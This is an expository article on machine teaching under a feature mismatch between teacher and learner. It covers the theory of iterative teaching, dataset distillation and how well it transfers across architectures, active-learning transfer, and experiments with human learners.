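The gradient for an example x is βGx, where β measures how the loss changes with the prediction. For a regression learner, β is the prediction minus the label. The learner's step is therefore w_new = w − ηβGx. Multiplying both sides by Gᵀ gives the step in the teacher's features:

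v_new = v − ηβMx, where M = GᵀG.

A teacher who assumes shared features expects the learner to move to v − ηβx. The teacher's value for β is correct, because β depends only on the prediction and the label. But M stretches some directions more than others, so the learner moves along Mx instead of x. For the picture frames, M multiplies height by 3.28², or about 10.8, and leaves width unchanged. The factor is squared because the unit conversion applies twice. A height in feet is 3.28 times the number in metres, so the learner changes its price per foot by 3.28 times as much, and each dollar per foot equals 3.28 dollars per metre.

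Watching the learner doesn't solve this problem by itself. Suppose the teacher sees the mistake and shows another example of the same size, now along the new error. The error in the price of height has already gone from $10 to $98, and it goes on to $952 and then $9,293. (These later examples would have no width, which is impossible for a frame but not for features in general.)

Smaller steps prevent the overshoot, at a price. If a regression learner always receives an example along its remaining error, and all these examples have the same length, each step multiplies the error by I − αM, where I is the identity matrix and α = η‖x‖². Along a direction that M stretches by a factor of λ, the error shrinks by 1 − αλ. The teacher has to keep α small enough for the largest λ, and this makes progress slow along the direction with the smallest. The best compromise is

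α = 2/(λ_max + λ_min),

and the worst-case error then shrinks at each step by a factor of

(κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ = λ_max/λ_min.

The table gives the number of examples needed to reduce the error to 1% of its initial size. The counts are illustrative and were calculated from the formulas, not measured on a real learner. The last column uses a more general bound from Liu and colleagues' second paper on the subject, *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, with the step size that best suits that bound.

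| κ | Error left after each step | Examples with the best fixed step | Examples by the general bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 82% | 23 | 917 |
| 100 | 98% | 231 | 92,099 |

A learner that mixes feet and metres has a κ of 10.8, so it needs 25 examples, while a learner with the teacher's features needs one. The general bound is much higher because it combines two worst cases, in which the learner's step is as long as it would be along the most stretched direction but only as useful as it would be along the least stretched one. Both can't be true of the same step unless κ is 1.

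If the learner lacked a feature that the target needs, λ_min would be zero and κ infinite, and some of the error would never shrink.

A teacher that knew M would again need only one example. It would choose x so that Mx, rather than x, lies along the error. In the picture-frame case, the example would be a frame 1.35 metres wide and about 13 centimetres high, priced at $14.78. A learner that measures height in feet would get both prices right from this example.

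### Examining the learner

The teacher in the second paper doesn't know G and can't see the learner's parameters, but it can ask for predictions. Liu and colleagues call it the active teacher, and it repeats four steps:

1. Ask the learner for its predictions on a set of items. The paper calls this an exam.
2. Work out which parameters v, in the teacher's own features, would produce those answers. This estimate is the virtual learner.
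3. Choose the example that would bring the virtual learner closest to v*, by the same trade-off between difficulty and usefulness.
4. Show the learner that example. The learner describes it in its own features and takes a step.

After the first lesson in feet and metres, the teacher might ask for the price of two frames, both one metre wide, with heights of one metre and two metres. The learner answers about $118 and $225. The difference, just under $108, is its price for a metre of height, which leaves $10 for a metre of width. The teacher now knows what the learner would charge for any frame, without knowing that feet were involved.

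In general, each numerical answer to a question q gives one equation, v·q = answer. A teacher with d features needs d such equations, from linearly independent questions, regardless of how many features the learner has.

| Learner's answer | Questions per exam | With 24 features |
|---|---|---|
| A number or a probability | d | 24 |
| The number if it is positive, otherwise 0 | 2d | 48 |
| Yes or no | order of d², times logarithmic factors | order of 576, times logarithmic factors |

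A probability is as informative as the learner's score because the teacher can convert the probability back into the score. If a logistic regression learner answers 0.88, its score is about 2. If the learner reports negative scores as zero, as the loss of a support vector machine does, the teacher asks about both q and −q, and one of the two answers gives the score.

A yes-or-no answer shows only which side of the boundary an item falls on, so the teacher needs a series of questions to estimate the direction of v, and more of them for greater accuracy. It can't find the length of v this way, because doubling all the parameters changes none of the answers. Liu and colleagues assume that the teacher already knows the length. This is a strong assumption, because the length is that of Gᵀw, which even the learner couldn't calculate without knowing the teacher's features.

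For numerical answers, the paper counts d questions for the whole lesson, because the teacher can reuse the same questions in every exam. But the learner has to answer them again in each exam, so with κ = 100 and 24 features, the 231 examples in the table would require 231 exams and 5,544 answers.

### When one exam is enough

A single exam suffices if G preserves lengths, so that GᵀG = I. One such map turns a position given as distances east and north into distances northeast and northwest. The learner's numbers are all different from the teacher's, but M is the identity, so the learner's steps in the teacher's features are exactly the ones the teacher expects. After one exam at the start, the teacher can update its virtual learner by calculation alone. Liu and colleagues prove that a small mistake in that exam stays small. (Their proof treats the real and the virtual learner as making the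 same-sized update, which is harmless as long as the steps are not too long.)

This depends on the learner changing only when the teacher shows it an example. Liu and colleagues also consider a learner that forgets, which they model as a random shift in its parameters after every example. A teacher that examines this learner once and then calculates its later states will gradually lose track of them. In an experiment with handwritten digits, where teacher and learner shared their features, forgetting greatly slowed learning under such a teacher. A teacher that kept examining the learner still clearly sped up learning.

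Inaccurate exams can also remove most of the benefit. To keep the number of examples logarithmic in 1/ε, the teacher's error about the learner has to be small compared with the learner's remaining distance from the target, so the exams must get more precise as the lesson goes on. If the error after t examples is only of order 1/t², the guarantee for the squared distance weakens to order 1/t, which random examples also achieve on suitable losses. The teacher then asks fewer questions but has to show many more examples.

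There is no guarantee of fast teaching if the learner answers only yes or no and the teacher has to take both its exam questions and its examples from a fixed pool. In that case the teacher may never be able to determine v exactly. Ten items, for example, can be split in only a limited number of ways, and the teacher can't distinguish between parameters that split them in the same way. Once the teacher has asked about every item, it can't narrow its estimate further, and the learner may stop improving when its distance from the target is about as large as the remaining uncertainty. Liu and colleagues leave open whether another method would work.

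The active teacher chooses every example as if M were the identity and uses the next exam to correct the result. It could learn more from the exams. If it examines the learner before and after an example, it can observe the change in v, which is −ηβMx, and it already knows β and x. After d examples in independent directions, it could therefore calculate ηM, choose the next example so that ηMx lies along the remaining error, and finish. With 24 features, this would take 25 examples whatever the value of κ, compared with 231 for the active teacher at κ = 100. This method requires exact answers and a free choice of examples, and rounding errors could spoil it when κ is large.

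### The experiments with digits

Liu and colleagues tested the active teacher on artificial data and on images of handwritten digits. In the artificial tests with numerical answers or probabilities, the learner made no progress for about as many rounds as there were features, because the teacher was giving its exam. It then converged faster than with random examples. In most of these tests G preserved lengths, so one exam was enough, and they therefore provide little evidence about the values of κ at which teaching becomes slow.

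In the more demanding digit experiment, the learner was a logistic regression that had to distinguish 7 from 9 and could answer exam questions only with one of those digits. The researchers used two random projections to turn each image's pixels into two sets of 24 numbers, one for the teacher and one for the learner. They compared this teacher with a random teacher and an omniscient one, which shared the learner's features and had access to its parameters.

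The active teacher did about as well as the omniscient one. It was slightly ahead at first and fell behind later, which Liu and colleagues attribute to errors in its estimates. Both converged much faster than the random teacher. Two independent projections of the same pixels usually don't determine each other, so an exact map from the teacher's features to the learner's probably didn't exist here. If so, the method worked despite a mismatch that its theory doesn't cover.

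However, the plots compare only the number of teaching examples and leave out the rounds the teacher spent on exams. According to the theory, each exam with yes-or-no answers takes on the order of 576 questions, times logarithmic factors, and this teacher held one before every example. The teacher knew the right answers, so it could have shown the learner those questions as labelled examples instead. A random teacher with the same number of rounds would have supplied hundreds of examples for every one the active teacher chose. The experiment therefore shows that a teacher can choose good examples when its features differ from the learner's, but not that examining the learner is worth the effort.

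The teacher had to take its teaching examples from the pool, but it could also invent new items for its exams, which avoided the case with no guarantee.

Their first paper contains two less demanding methods. The imitation teacher queries the learner once per example, compares the answer with the prediction of its own virtual learner, and moves the virtual learner a little towards the answer. The surrogate teacher uses the learner's predictions on candidate items, without a virtual learner. It replaces usefulness with the learner's loss minus the teacher's loss on the same item. For convex losses, this difference is never greater than the true usefulness, but it can be much smaller.

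When the teacher and learner used different features, both methods beat random examples in most of the tests on artificial data. The surrogate teacher did poorly with a support vector machine, possibly because the difference in losses was a bad estimate there. The imitation teacher was more reliable. It came close to the omniscient teacher on distinguishing 0 from 1 and 3 from 5, and it did so without relying on large exams that were left out of the count.

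### What the method takes for granted

The derivation needs a linear learner and a linear map; a one-to-one map isn't enough. Suppose the learner records the square of a frame's height. No two heights have the same square, so the map is one-to-one, but a price per square metre of height can't reproduce a price per metre. The target is therefore outside the learner's class, and no v describes the learner's predictions on all frames.

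A teacher could detect this with one more question, but the active teacher does not check. If the learner is linear, two answers determine both prices, so the teacher can predict the third answer. If the learner's price rises by one amount when a frame grows from one metre high to two, and by a different amount when it grows from two to three, the teacher's model of the learner is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that a one-to-one map isn't essential in practice. In the first paper, Liu and colleagues trained three neural networks with six, nine and twelve convolutional layers to classify small photographs. They taught the last layer of the smallest network, using the last layers of the larger ones as targets. The last layer is a linear learner whose features come from the layers below it, and there may be no exact map between different networks' features. Both the surrogate and the imitation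 teacher still sped up training. The other layers stayed fixed, though, so the learner's features didn't change during teaching, whereas they would if the whole network were trained.

The teacher also has to know the learner's loss. The learning rate η is less of a problem, since the second paper suggests showing the learner one random example between two exams and calculating the rate from the change. When the teacher and learner use different features, this gives the product ηM rather than η alone, because doubling the learner's rate has exactly the same effect in the teacher's features as making all the learner's own features √2 times as large. The teacher doesn't need to separate η from M.

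Liu and colleagues describe their conditions on G as too strong for most practical cases and list relaxing them as an open problem.

### Teaching functions instead of parameters

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Iterative Machine Teaching*, drop the linear model. They describe the learner by its whole prediction function f, and an example x changes its prediction for any other item x′ by

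−ηβK(x, x′).

The kernel K measures how strongly an example at x affects the prediction at x′. For a linear learner with different features, K(x, x′) is x·Mx′, where M is the matrix that disrupted the teacher's plans. The same formula, with a different K, covers learners whose features are nonlinear functions of the teacher's.

At each step, the greedy teacher shows the item on which the learner's prediction is furthest from the target. It needs the learner's outputs but not its loss, learning rate or features, so it can't be wrong about the features. The item with the largest error isn't always the best choice, because the length of the step also depends on K(x, x), which the rule ignores. A learner would take longer steps on items for which its features make K(x, x) large.

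This method needs more of the learner's outputs than the active teacher did. With d features, the active teacher could work out the learner's prediction for every item from d numerical answers. Without a linear model, the greedy teacher has to see the learner's output on each candidate at every step, so a pool of 10,000 requires 10,000 outputs per step. The guarantees are also weaker. For random examples, the bound on the number of steps is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is now the tolerated squared gradient, so making the tolerance ten times smaller makes the bound ten times larger.

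Zhang and colleagues prove that a greedy step reduces the loss by at least as much as a random one from the same starting function. They conclude that greedy teaching needs fewer steps overall, but this doesn't follow from comparing single steps, because the greedily taught and randomly taught learners have different functions after the first step. The earlier work on parameters needed its extra condition for the same reason.

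The learner must still be able to represent the target function, and the learning rate must still stay below a limit that falls as the kernel's largest value rises. This limit rules out overshoots like the one in the picture-frame example, but a teacher who doesn't know the rate or the kernel can't tell whether the rate is below it.

In one of their experiments, the learner's function was a greyscale image, which assigns a shade of grey to each position, and each example was one position with its correct shade. The learner started with an image of an 8 and had to reach an image of a 0. The greedy teacher reduced the error much faster than random examples did. When the teacher could choose from only 80% of the positions, the learner never quite reached the target because no examples corrected it at the other positions.

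### Larger learners

*Nonparametric Teaching for Graph Property Learners* (2025) extends the theory to neural networks that predict properties of graphs. In *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend it to transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer's kernel changes as it trains, but they argue that it approaches the theory's fixed kernel. Their argument is mainly for a network with one layer and one attention head, though they then use the greedy rule on much larger networks.

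Choosing the training sequences with the largest errors reduced training time by 12% to 13% for three older language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, that were fine-tuned on mathematics, programming and conversation. Most scores rose slightly. On a test of school mathematics, Mistral went from 69.1 to 71.3 and LLaMA 2 from 43.0 to 43.5, but LLaMA 2 became slightly worse at conversation.

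Their experiment with an image model includes the more useful comparison, against random subsets of the data. The second and third rows use the same schedule for how much data to select and how often to reselect it. In the third, the teacher drew items at random, favouring those with large errors.

| Training data | Time in minutes | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
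| All of it | 1,234 | 92.2% | 51.9 |
| Random subsets | 966 | 88.6% | 45.3 |
| Subsets that favour large errors | 995 | 92.1% | 52.2 |

The time saved comes from using less data, and the choice of data prevents the loss of accuracy that using less would otherwise cause. Always choosing the items with the largest errors, as the greedy theory recommends, gave 91.8% and 49.5, so some randomness helped.

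These times include checking the learner, which the plots of the digit experiment left out. The teacher saved time only when it chose new subsets less and less often as training went on. When it chose them at fixed intervals, training took between 1,285 and 1,319 minutes, longer than training on all the data without a teacher, although most of the scores improved.

These results show that a teacher can teach a large network using only the network's outputs, but they leave open how well a teacher that plans in its own features would do. The target was the set of correct labels, and the teacher read the learner's outputs directly, with no features of its own that could differ from the learner's.

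### Other ways to learn about the learner

The learner can help the teacher form an accurate model of it. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), a robot that is learning a person's preferences uses machine teaching to choose what to tell that person about its own beliefs, so that the person's model of the robot becomes accurate as quickly as possible. The robot reports its beliefs instead of having the person test it. To choose these reports, the robot needs a model of what the person already believes, so the risk of a wrong model moves from the teacher to the learner.

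A learner can also draw conclusions from the teacher's choice of one example over another. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how programs learn from people's corrections to images, warns that such a learner can lose the whole benefit if the teacher doesn't choose examples the way the learner assumes.

*Teaching the Harness* (2026) applies the cycle of exams and lessons to language models with fixed parameters. A stronger model watches a weaker one attempt tasks, revises its description of the weaker model, tests that description with probes, and writes instructions that must pass a test before the weaker model uses them. The study compares this teacher with one that has no information about its student. Since the student takes no gradient steps, the teacher has no M to discover, but its instructions can still suit a different student better.

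*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024) measures how similar the teacher's and the student's descriptions of the same items are, without mapping one set of features to the other. It predicts the student's performance from this similarity and the teacher's error rate. The researchers used these predictions to assign students to teachers in simulations with items on a 6-by-6 grid, and found that it wasn't enough to choose teachers by accuracy alone. A teacher can't use a similarity score to choose the next example, as it can with an estimate of v, but the score is also meaningful for learners whose features can't be obtained by multiplying the teacher's by a matrix.

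## Experiments with examples chosen for a different learner

Researchers can measure the effect of a mismatch by choosing examples for one learner and training another on them. The result is easiest to interpret with two comparisons. Training the second learner on examples chosen for it shows how much the mismatch hurt its performance, and training it on random examples shows whether the mismatched examples were still better. Many experiments include only one of these comparisons. They also tend to change several things at once. Two real networks usually differ in their features, hypothesis classes and training methods, whereas the teacher and learner in the digit experiment with random projections differed only in their features.

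### Images made for one network

Dataset distillation is probably the closest thing in deep learning to a minimal teaching set. It makes new training examples instead of picking existing ones. A program adjusts the pixels of a few images until a network trained on them does nearly as well as one trained on the full dataset.

Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, do this by imitating ordinary training. They train many networks on the real images and save each network's parameters after every pass through the data. Then they repeat four steps:

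1. Pick a saved set of parameters θ and copy it into a student network.
2. Train the student for a few steps on the synthetic images, which takes it to θ_student.
3. Look up θ_real, the parameters that the original network reached from θ after many more steps on real images.
4. Adjust the pixels to reduce ‖θ_student − θ_real‖² / ‖θ − θ_real‖².

The parameters move less in the later stages of training, and the division keeps those stages from counting too little. The images steer a network's parameters along a path, and a network with a different architecture has different parameters, so the images depend closely on one architecture.

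The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. A simple convolutional network (ConvNet in the tables) reached 65.3% accuracy when trained on ten synthetic images per class, compared with 26.0% on ten random photographs per class and 84.8% on all 50,000.

Cazenavette and colleagues then trained three other architectures on images made for the ConvNet. They included two earlier distillation methods for comparison. DSA matches single training steps instead of long stretches, and KIP makes its images for a theoretical network of infinite width.

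| Method | ConvNet | VGG | ResNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory matching | 64.3% | 50.3% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| DSA | 52.1% | 43.2% | 42.8% | 35.9% |
| KIP | 47.6% | 42.1% | 36.8% | 24.4% |

(The paper's text gives one image per class for this test and the caption gives ten. Only ten fits the ConvNet's scores.)

Cazenavette and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to changes in architecture, which seems generous given that accuracy falls by 14 to 30 points. But the mismatch may not account for the whole fall. AlexNet might do worse than the ConvNet with any 100 images, and the test doesn't include AlexNet's accuracy with random photographs or with images made for AlexNet.

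Comparing two methods on the same network avoids this problem. Trajectory matching beats DSA by 12 points on the ConvNet, 7 on VGG and 4 on ResNet, but does slightly worse on AlexNet. Much of what it gained by fitting the ConvNet more closely therefore did not transfer to the other networks.

The KIP images also allow a test in which only the width of the network changes. Cazenavette and colleagues compared ConvNets with 128 and 1,024 filters per layer, the wider of which is closer to the infinite width that KIP assumes. On CIFAR-10, the wider network did better by 12 points with one image per class, by 5 with ten and by 3 with fifty. The narrowing gap might mean that a mismatch matters less as the set grows. But the wider network may simply be better, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the narrower one did better by 2.5 points with one image per class and by 4.5 with ten.

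### Two methods that look equally good

*Progressive trajectory matching for medical dataset distillation* (2024) repeats the transfer test on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset. The methods again made their images for a ConvNet.

| Method | ConvNet | LeNet | ResNet18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 58.6% | 51.3% | 43.6% | 53.9% |
| Gradient matching | 57.6% | 44.4% | 34.2% | 40.7% |
| Trajectory matching | 50.9% | 45.0% | 44.7% | 45.1% |
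| Distribution matching | 50.7% | 41.6% | 42.8% | 41.3% |

Gradient matching adjusts the synthetic images until the network's gradient on them is close to its gradient on the real ones. A network with different features would have a different gradient. DSA also matches gradients, but it applies the same transformations to the real and synthetic images.

These two methods are one point apart on the ConvNet, but DSA leads by 9 points on ResNet18 and by 13 on AlexNet. A teacher who tested the images only on the ConvNet, the network they were made for, would have had no reason to prefer DSA. The transformations may help by keeping the images from depending on details that only one network uses.

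Trajectory matching lost only 6 points here from the ConvNet to ResNet18, compared with 18 from the ConvNet to a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The loss therefore varies a great deal with the data and the exact networks.

A later paper, *Improve Cross-Architecture Generalization on Dataset Distillation* (2024), aims to reduce the loss in performance across architectures for gradient matching. A survey, *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), reports that gradient matching can be sensitive to the learning-rate schedule and other training settings. If so, images made for one network may work less well even on a network with the same architecture but different training settings. The teacher would then be wrong about the learner's algorithm but right about its features and hypothesis class.

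### Texts that another model selected

Distilled images transfer badly, possibly because they are artificial. Active learning, which selects items for labeling when a model's predictions on them are uncertain, provides a test with real examples. Because labels are expensive, people keep them and may train a new model years later on examples selected using an old one.

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested this on four collections of short texts, including film reviews, customer reviews and questions to sort by subject. They used three kinds of model: a support vector machine that works from word counts, a convolutional network, and an LSTM (a network that reads words in order). Each model started with a small random sample and then selected more texts by one of three rules. Lowell and colleagues trained all three models on each selection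 and compared the results with training on the same number of random texts. They averaged every result over ten runs.

Models trained on their own selections beat random data in 39 of 64 comparisons (61%), while models trained on another model's selection did so in 48 of 128 (37.5%).

The differences were mostly small. With uncertainty sampling, the most common selection rule, the paper's tables show that training on a model's own selection scored an average of 0.3 points higher than training on random data, while training on another model's selection scored an average of 0.3 points lower. Using another model's selection therefore lowered the score by about 0.6 points, which is more than the model gained by using its own selection instead of random data.

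Some losses were far larger. On customer reviews, with a fifth of the available texts, the convolutional network scored 74.1% when trained on random texts and 74.9% when trained on texts it had selected by the committee rule, which picks items on which several versions of a model disagree. It scored only 65.2% when trained on texts the LSTM had selected by the same rule. The LSTM's selection also lowered the LSTM's own score, but by less than three points.

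Some losses of this kind have causes other than a mismatch. On the question-sorting task, the convolutional network's committee selection lowered the support vector machine's accuracy from 68.5% to 63.1%, but it lowered the convolutional network's own accuracy even more, from 70.9% to 62.8%. If only the transfer result had been reported, the change of model would have seemed to be the cause.

Transfer worked much better on a second task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. Lowell and colleagues used two models and two collections of text, and every selection was at least as good as random data for both models. In one comparison, a model scored 73.8 with random sentences, 75.5 with its own selection and 75.4 with the other model's. One possible reason is that both models can learn little from sentences without names, so both skip them.

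These experiments changed both the features and the hypothesis class. The support vector machine used word counts, while both networks started from the same pretrained word vectors but combined them differently. While trying to reproduce an earlier study, Lowell and colleagues also noticed that starting from a different set of word vectors changed the results considerably. That switch changed only the features, but they had not set out to measure its effect.

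One experiment tested whether training on another model's selection led a network to learn different features. For each test text, all the others were ranked by their similarity to it, once after the network had trained on its own selection and once after it had trained on another model's. With uncertainty sampling, the average correlations between the two rankings were all 0.96 or higher. The selections changed the networks' accuracy without changing their features much.

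### Small and large models of one family

Developers of language models often depend on examples chosen for a different learner. They can't afford to train a large model on every dataset they are considering, so they train small ones and assume the large one will respond the same way. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested this assumption and found it mostly holds.

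Researchers trained models of different sizes on ten datasets, such as books, Wikipedia articles and selections made by algorithms, and measured each model's loss on six tests. The datasets that were good for a model with 57 million parameters were generally also good for one with 760 million, although the small model had trained with 175 times less computation. The two models' losses were often highly correlated even on tests where the small model did no better than guessing. The correlation was weaker for the smallest models, which trained with 370 times less computation, but only on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two tests made up of factual questions.

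Agreement about whole datasets is not quite what a teacher needs. A small model and a large one could agree that Wikipedia is better than computer code and still disagree about which ten articles to read first. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore also looked at single examples, using image classifiers. They gave each training image i a weight τᵢ and predicted the loss on a test image as the sum of the weights of the images in the training set:

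predicted loss = Σ τᵢ, over all images i in the training set.

The researchers scored the weights by training networks on random subsets of the data and correlating the predicted losses with the actual ones. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, weights calculated from the largest network scored 0.21 on that network, and weights calculated from networks up to 1,000 times smaller scored at least 0.19.

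The mismatch therefore reduced the score by only a tenth. But 0.21 is low when perfect prediction scores 1, so the weights give little information about single images even when they come from the right network. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute this to the limits of current methods and to randomness in training, and acknowledge that better methods might behave differently.

Their last experiment comes closest to teaching, and it makes both comparisons that a mismatch experiment needs, with random data and with the learner's own selections. They used models with 125 million parameters or more to select training data for the model with 760 million, aiming for high accuracy on SQuAD or on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. All the selections were much better than random data. Smaller models' selections were as good as the large model's own, but the benefit began to shrink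 when the small model's training used only a quarter as much computation as the large model's.

### Why some examples transfer and others don't

These results are compatible because the experiments differ in nearly every way. Khaddaj and colleagues changed a model's size but kept its design. The smaller and larger models probably learn similar features, with the larger one learning more of them. Cazenavette and colleagues tested their images on models with different designs from the one the images were made for.

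The size of the training set could matter as much. The ConvNet had 100 images, while the language model with 760 million parameters trained on about 15 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A teacher who shows very few examples has to pick the ones that rule out one particular learner's competing hypotheses. A large set probably contains most of what a different learner needs. On the row of 1,000 points, the 93 spaced-out examples were safer than the threshold pair because they included much more than a threshold learner needs. A teacher who wants this kind of safety has to give up most of the reduction in the number of examples.

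Artificial examples can also fit one learner more closely than real ones can, because the program can set every pixel to suit the network. When Cazenavette and colleagues distilled a set of classes that were all yellowish, the banana came out noticeably greener than in a set of assorted fruit, presumably because yellow no longer helped to tell the classes apart.

However, real examples do not guarantee transfer. Lowell and colleagues used only real texts, roughly 300 to 1,700 at a time, and the benefit still disappeared on most classification tasks. Their selection rules may be part of the reason. Uncertainty sampling selects items near a model's current boundary, and an item that is borderline for one learner can be easy for another, as with the decision stumps. The method that Khaddaj and colleagues used instead selects data expected to improve accuracy on a given test. Two models could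 agree on which data would help while being unsure about different items.

An experiment could separate these explanations by distilling images for a narrow network, training wider networks of the same design on sets of increasing size, and comparing each result with that from training on random photographs. The KIP comparison does part of this but doesn't test random photographs on the wider network.

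### What a teacher needs to know about a person

Researchers can't teach the same person twice from the same starting point, so they often try a teaching method on simulated people first. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) uses examples to teach a person when to rely on a program's prediction or their own judgement. Its simulations compared teachers who lacked different information about the learner.

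With 30 examples, a teacher who didn't know the learner's prior beliefs did as well as one who did, but a teacher who didn't know how the learner would judge the items unaided did much worse. Rough knowledge of those judgments was enough. In one setting, the teacher's estimates of the learner's error rate on each group of items could be off by 0.25 without a noticeable effect. None of these teachers was wrong about which rules the learner could consider. The result for prior beliefs fits what Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues found for a learner's initial scores.

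### People who see the items in different places

*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* tests a mismatch of features between teacher and student on real people. Each item's features are its row and column in a grid. The researchers create the mismatch by swapping items in the teacher's grid, so the teacher is wrong about where the student sees some of them.

Similarity is measured by calculating the distance between every pair of items in the teacher's grid and in the student's, then correlating the two lists of distances. The result is 1 if the grids are identical or if one is the other turned on its side, because turning a grid doesn't change any distances.

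The teacher is a program that shows one labelled item per category, the one nearest the category's centre in the teacher's grid. It expects the student to give every other item the label of the nearest example. Suppose a 6-by-6 grid has four categories, one in each quarter. A teacher with the right grid shows the middle item of each quarter, and a student who goes by the nearest example labels everything correctly. A teacher with a scrambled grid might instead show the item from the inner corner of the top-left quarter. Its label is still correct, but this example is closer to two items in the neighbouring quarters than their own examples are, so the student gets those two wrong.

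The experiment had 480 participants, 20 in each of 24 conditions. Half saw a blank 6-by-6 grid and half saw a 7-by-7 grid of dinosaur drawings, arranged by shape. The categories were either quarters or columns of the grid. For each of these four combinations, the researchers used six teachers that varied in their similarity to the student. The table gives the correlation between the teacher's similarity and the participants' average accuracy.

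| Items | Quarters | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Blank cells | 0.91 (p = 0.013) | 0.59 (p = 0.221) |
| Dinosaurs | 0.52 (p = 0.286) | 0.86 (p = 0.027) |

All four correlations are positive, but each is based on only six teachers, so two of them could easily be due to chance. When the researchers combined quarters and columns, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with a 2.1% increase in accuracy for the blank grid (p = 0.054) and a 1.4% increase for the dinosaurs (p = 0.037). The evidence for a positive effect is fairly convincing, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

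When the categories were columns, many participants didn't use the nearest example. Some filled in the grid with patterns, as if laying tiles, and the researchers suspect that people strongly expect categories not to be columns. So the teacher was sometimes wrong about the students' preferences among rules as well as about their features, and the experiment can't fully separate the two errors.

### Is a similar teacher better than an accurate one?

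In one experiment, students of a teacher who made no mistakes but had a similarity of 0.3 did about as well as students of a teacher who mislabeled 40% of the items but had a similarity of 0.8.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because no participant saw a wrong label. The researchers simulated the teacher's errors afterwards by changing some of the true categories and rescoring the same answers. People shown wrong labels might notice that the labels made no sense and ignore them, or become confused and do worse everywhere.

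A purely simulated school of 1,000 students and 30 teachers, with varied grids and error rates, allows a cleaner comparison. Students needed 45% accuracy to pass, and guessing would give about 17%.

| How students get their teacher | Average accuracy | Students who pass |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33% | 9% |
| Everyone gets the most accurate teacher | 39% | 20% |
| By similarity and accuracy together | 39% | 23% |
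| Best possible assignment | 49% | 54% |

Taking similarity into account raised the pass rate by three points but did not raise the average. In three other simulations, with dinosaurs or with students in clusters, it raised the average by one or two points compared with the most accurate teacher. So in this setting, a teacher's accuracy alone accounted for most of what the method could predict.

The last row shows how much a better choice of teacher could still help. Similarity may predict so little of this because it averages over every pair of items, while the student sees only one example per category. Two teachers can have the same similarity score even though one has misplaced the items it will show and the other has misplaced items it will never use.

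A teacher who knows the students' grids can avoid the problem. In simulations, such a teacher tried 100 random sets of examples, worked out how each student would answer, and kept the set with the highest average accuracy. This raised accuracy by up to 10 points for students whose grids were unlike everyone else's. The benefit shrank as the group grew, because one set of examples had to suit students with different grids.

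### Telling people what doesn't matter

A teacher can also change which rules people consider by telling them which features are irrelevant. Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues (2023), in *XAI with Machine Teaching When Humans Are (Not) Informed*, study this with a network that classifies pictures of letters, which may be rotated or resized. The network's rule is a Boolean function, which combines yes-or-no conditions. The teacher chooses pictures to explain the rule to a person, balancing the number of pictures against how faithfully the person's conclusion matches the network.

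The irrelevant features could quadruple the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose the rule depends on whether each of three letters is present. There are eight combinations, so a learner who considers every possible rule about the letters needs eight examples. If the learner thinks that size (large or small) might also matter, there are 16 combinations, and if rotation might matter too, there are 32. Telling the learner to ignore size and rotation would reduce the number of examples needed from 32 to eight.

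People don't consider every possible rule equally, so the real saving is probably smaller. Håvardstun and colleagues assume that learners strongly prefer some rules over others, and they model this preference with Karnaugh maps, a standard tool for finding the simplest formula for a Boolean function. In their human studies, they explored the effect of telling participants the essential features, and they report that people identified the rule more successfully from the chosen pictures than from random ones. This supports choosing examples for a learner with the assumed preferences, but measuring the value of the extra sentence requires comparing informed and uninformed people who see the same pictures.

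*Machine Teaching for Explainable AI* (2022), a master's thesis with a similar task, takes the opposite approach by introducing a simple language for describing the pictures, to bridge the gap between the network and its explanation. Descriptions in terms of letters leave out size and rotation, so nobody has to rule them out.

### Teachers who misjudge what learners believe

In the experiments so far, researchers created the mismatch deliberately. Human teachers also create mismatches unintentionally, because they have to guess what a learner thinks.

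One such mistake is about how people learn. *Does the public know what researchers know?*, a study of adults' beliefs about how young children learn words, reports that adults tend to dislike difficult learning conditions for themselves, such as lessons spread out over time, and assume that these conditions are bad for children too, although children may benefit from them. The study also suggests that adults are better at estimating abilities they can observe directly, such as which words a child says, than those they can't, such as memory span. A teacher with this bias could choose excellent examples but present them on a poor schedule, because the teacher is wrong about the learner's algorithm rather than its hypothesis class.

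Aboody and colleagues (2023), in *When Naïve Pedagogy Breaks Down*, studied a teacher's mistake about the hypothesis class itself. Adults who knew the answer to a simple problem chose examples for people who didn't. The teachers were confident that they had taught well, but their learners often failed to work out the answer. Using a computational model of rational teaching, the researchers found that the examples were highly informative for a learner considering only a few explanations, but the real learners were considering many more.

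In a second experiment, people who knew the answer judged what someone who didn't know it would believe. They expected that person to consider mainly explanations close to the correct one. A teacher makes the same mistake by assuming that the learner considers only thresholds when the learner also considers intervals, and the teacher's own knowledge seems to cause it.

In the third experiment, the researchers narrowed new learners' hypothesis class to the explanations the teachers had expected them to consider, then showed them the examples from the first experiment. The examples were now significantly more informative.
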